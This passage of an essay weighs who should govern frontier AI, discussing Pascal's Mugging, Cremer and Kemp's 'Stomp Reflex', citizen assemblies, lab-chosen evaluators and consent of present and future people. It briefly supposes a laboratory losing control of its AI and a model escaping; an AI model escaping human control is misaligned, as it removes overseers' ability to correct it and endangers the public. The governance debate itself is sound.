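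They compare this kind of reasoning to a thought experiment called Pascal's Mugging. A stranger says he is a wizard and offers Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the reward is so large that even a tiny chance of getting it makes the offer look good. A laboratory director could similarly promise a vast future in return for control of everyone's AI. The comparison is unfair to people who put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, though, since a risk that high would alarm most people who had never thought about the distant future.

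Cremer and Kemp accept that nearly every moral view opposes extinction. Their objection is more about who decides than about whether the danger is worth studying. They think governments tend to respond to threats by taking more power, a tendency they call the "Stomp Reflex", and that fear of extinction would be an ideal excuse. They also note that the organisations most likely to create dangerous technologies, such as armies and large technology companies, often control the means of surveillance too. They would rather consider banning or delaying a dangerous technology than build a powerful authority to manage it.

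Some advocates of democratic oversight want assemblies of ordinary citizens to discuss proposals for reducing risk, and a wider group of citizens to approve them. They argue that people with varied backgrounds make fewer mistakes together than a few similar experts do. They also think democracy is a safeguard, because ordinary citizens would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a slightly better chance of a distant utopia.

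The same citizens might well support strong restrictions on AI. Cremer and Kemp observe that the public is often more cautious than its government, and polls suggest that most Americans think the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. An assembly might therefore ask for a halt that many experts would consider excessive. It would also depend on those experts for information about unreleased models, and it might take months to reach a decision when an emergency required one within hours. A majority could also vote to take away a minority's rights, and Nozick would object to that as strongly as if a dictator had done it.

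Physicists had a similar argument about experiments that could conceivably have destroyed the planet. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects to letting scientists chosen by a facility's managers decide what risk is acceptable, since their views may differ from those of the public or risk specialists. AI laboratories choose many of their own evaluators, which raises the same concern. An evaluator may be able to estimate the chance that a model will escape, but that gives her no special authority to decide whether a 1% chance is worth taking.

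### People who cannot consent

Supporters of concentrated control argue that AI development also imposes risks on people without their consent. If a company publishes a model and a terrorist uses it to kill a million people, those people never agreed to the risk. Neither did the billions who might die if a laboratory lost control of its AI. Requiring everyone's consent to restrict a dangerous technology, but not to develop or release it, would give the advantage to whoever was willing to act first.

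Whatever a society does about frontier AI, some people will face a danger they did not choose. Consent therefore cannot be a reason to leave frontier AI unrestricted. This does not justify a small group taking control, because the people under its rule would not have consented either. People can still reasonably ask for a say in which danger they face and for a way to change the decision later.

Future people have no say in today's decision, and counting their interests could make either extinction or tyranny look worse, depending on the moral theory. If it is bad that people who could have lived happily never exist, extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, disagrees. She thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people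 from being born. If people who never exist have no complaint, as her view implies, people born under a permanent tyranny still would, because they would suffer under it.

A person's inability to consent sometimes gives someone else authority to act for him. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious man if waiting would kill him and most people in his position would agree to the operation. But she may do only what the emergency requires, and when he wakes he can refuse further treatment or sue her. She may not keep him sedated for years on the grounds that she makes better medical decisions than he does. A government could claim similar authority to stop a dangerous system when the public had no time to decide. But most of the public is able to give or refuse consent, and a ten-year project leaves plenty of time to ask for it.

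Consent today may not be enough to justify an arrangement that nobody can end. John Stuart Mill thought a person could not freely sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. Robert Nozick thought a free society would allow it, but even on his view a person can sell only himself, not his grandchildren. If voters approved permanent control of frontier AI by a single project, they would be deciding for people not yet born. A new vote every few years would give each generation the chance to refuse, as long as somebody outside the project could enforce the result.
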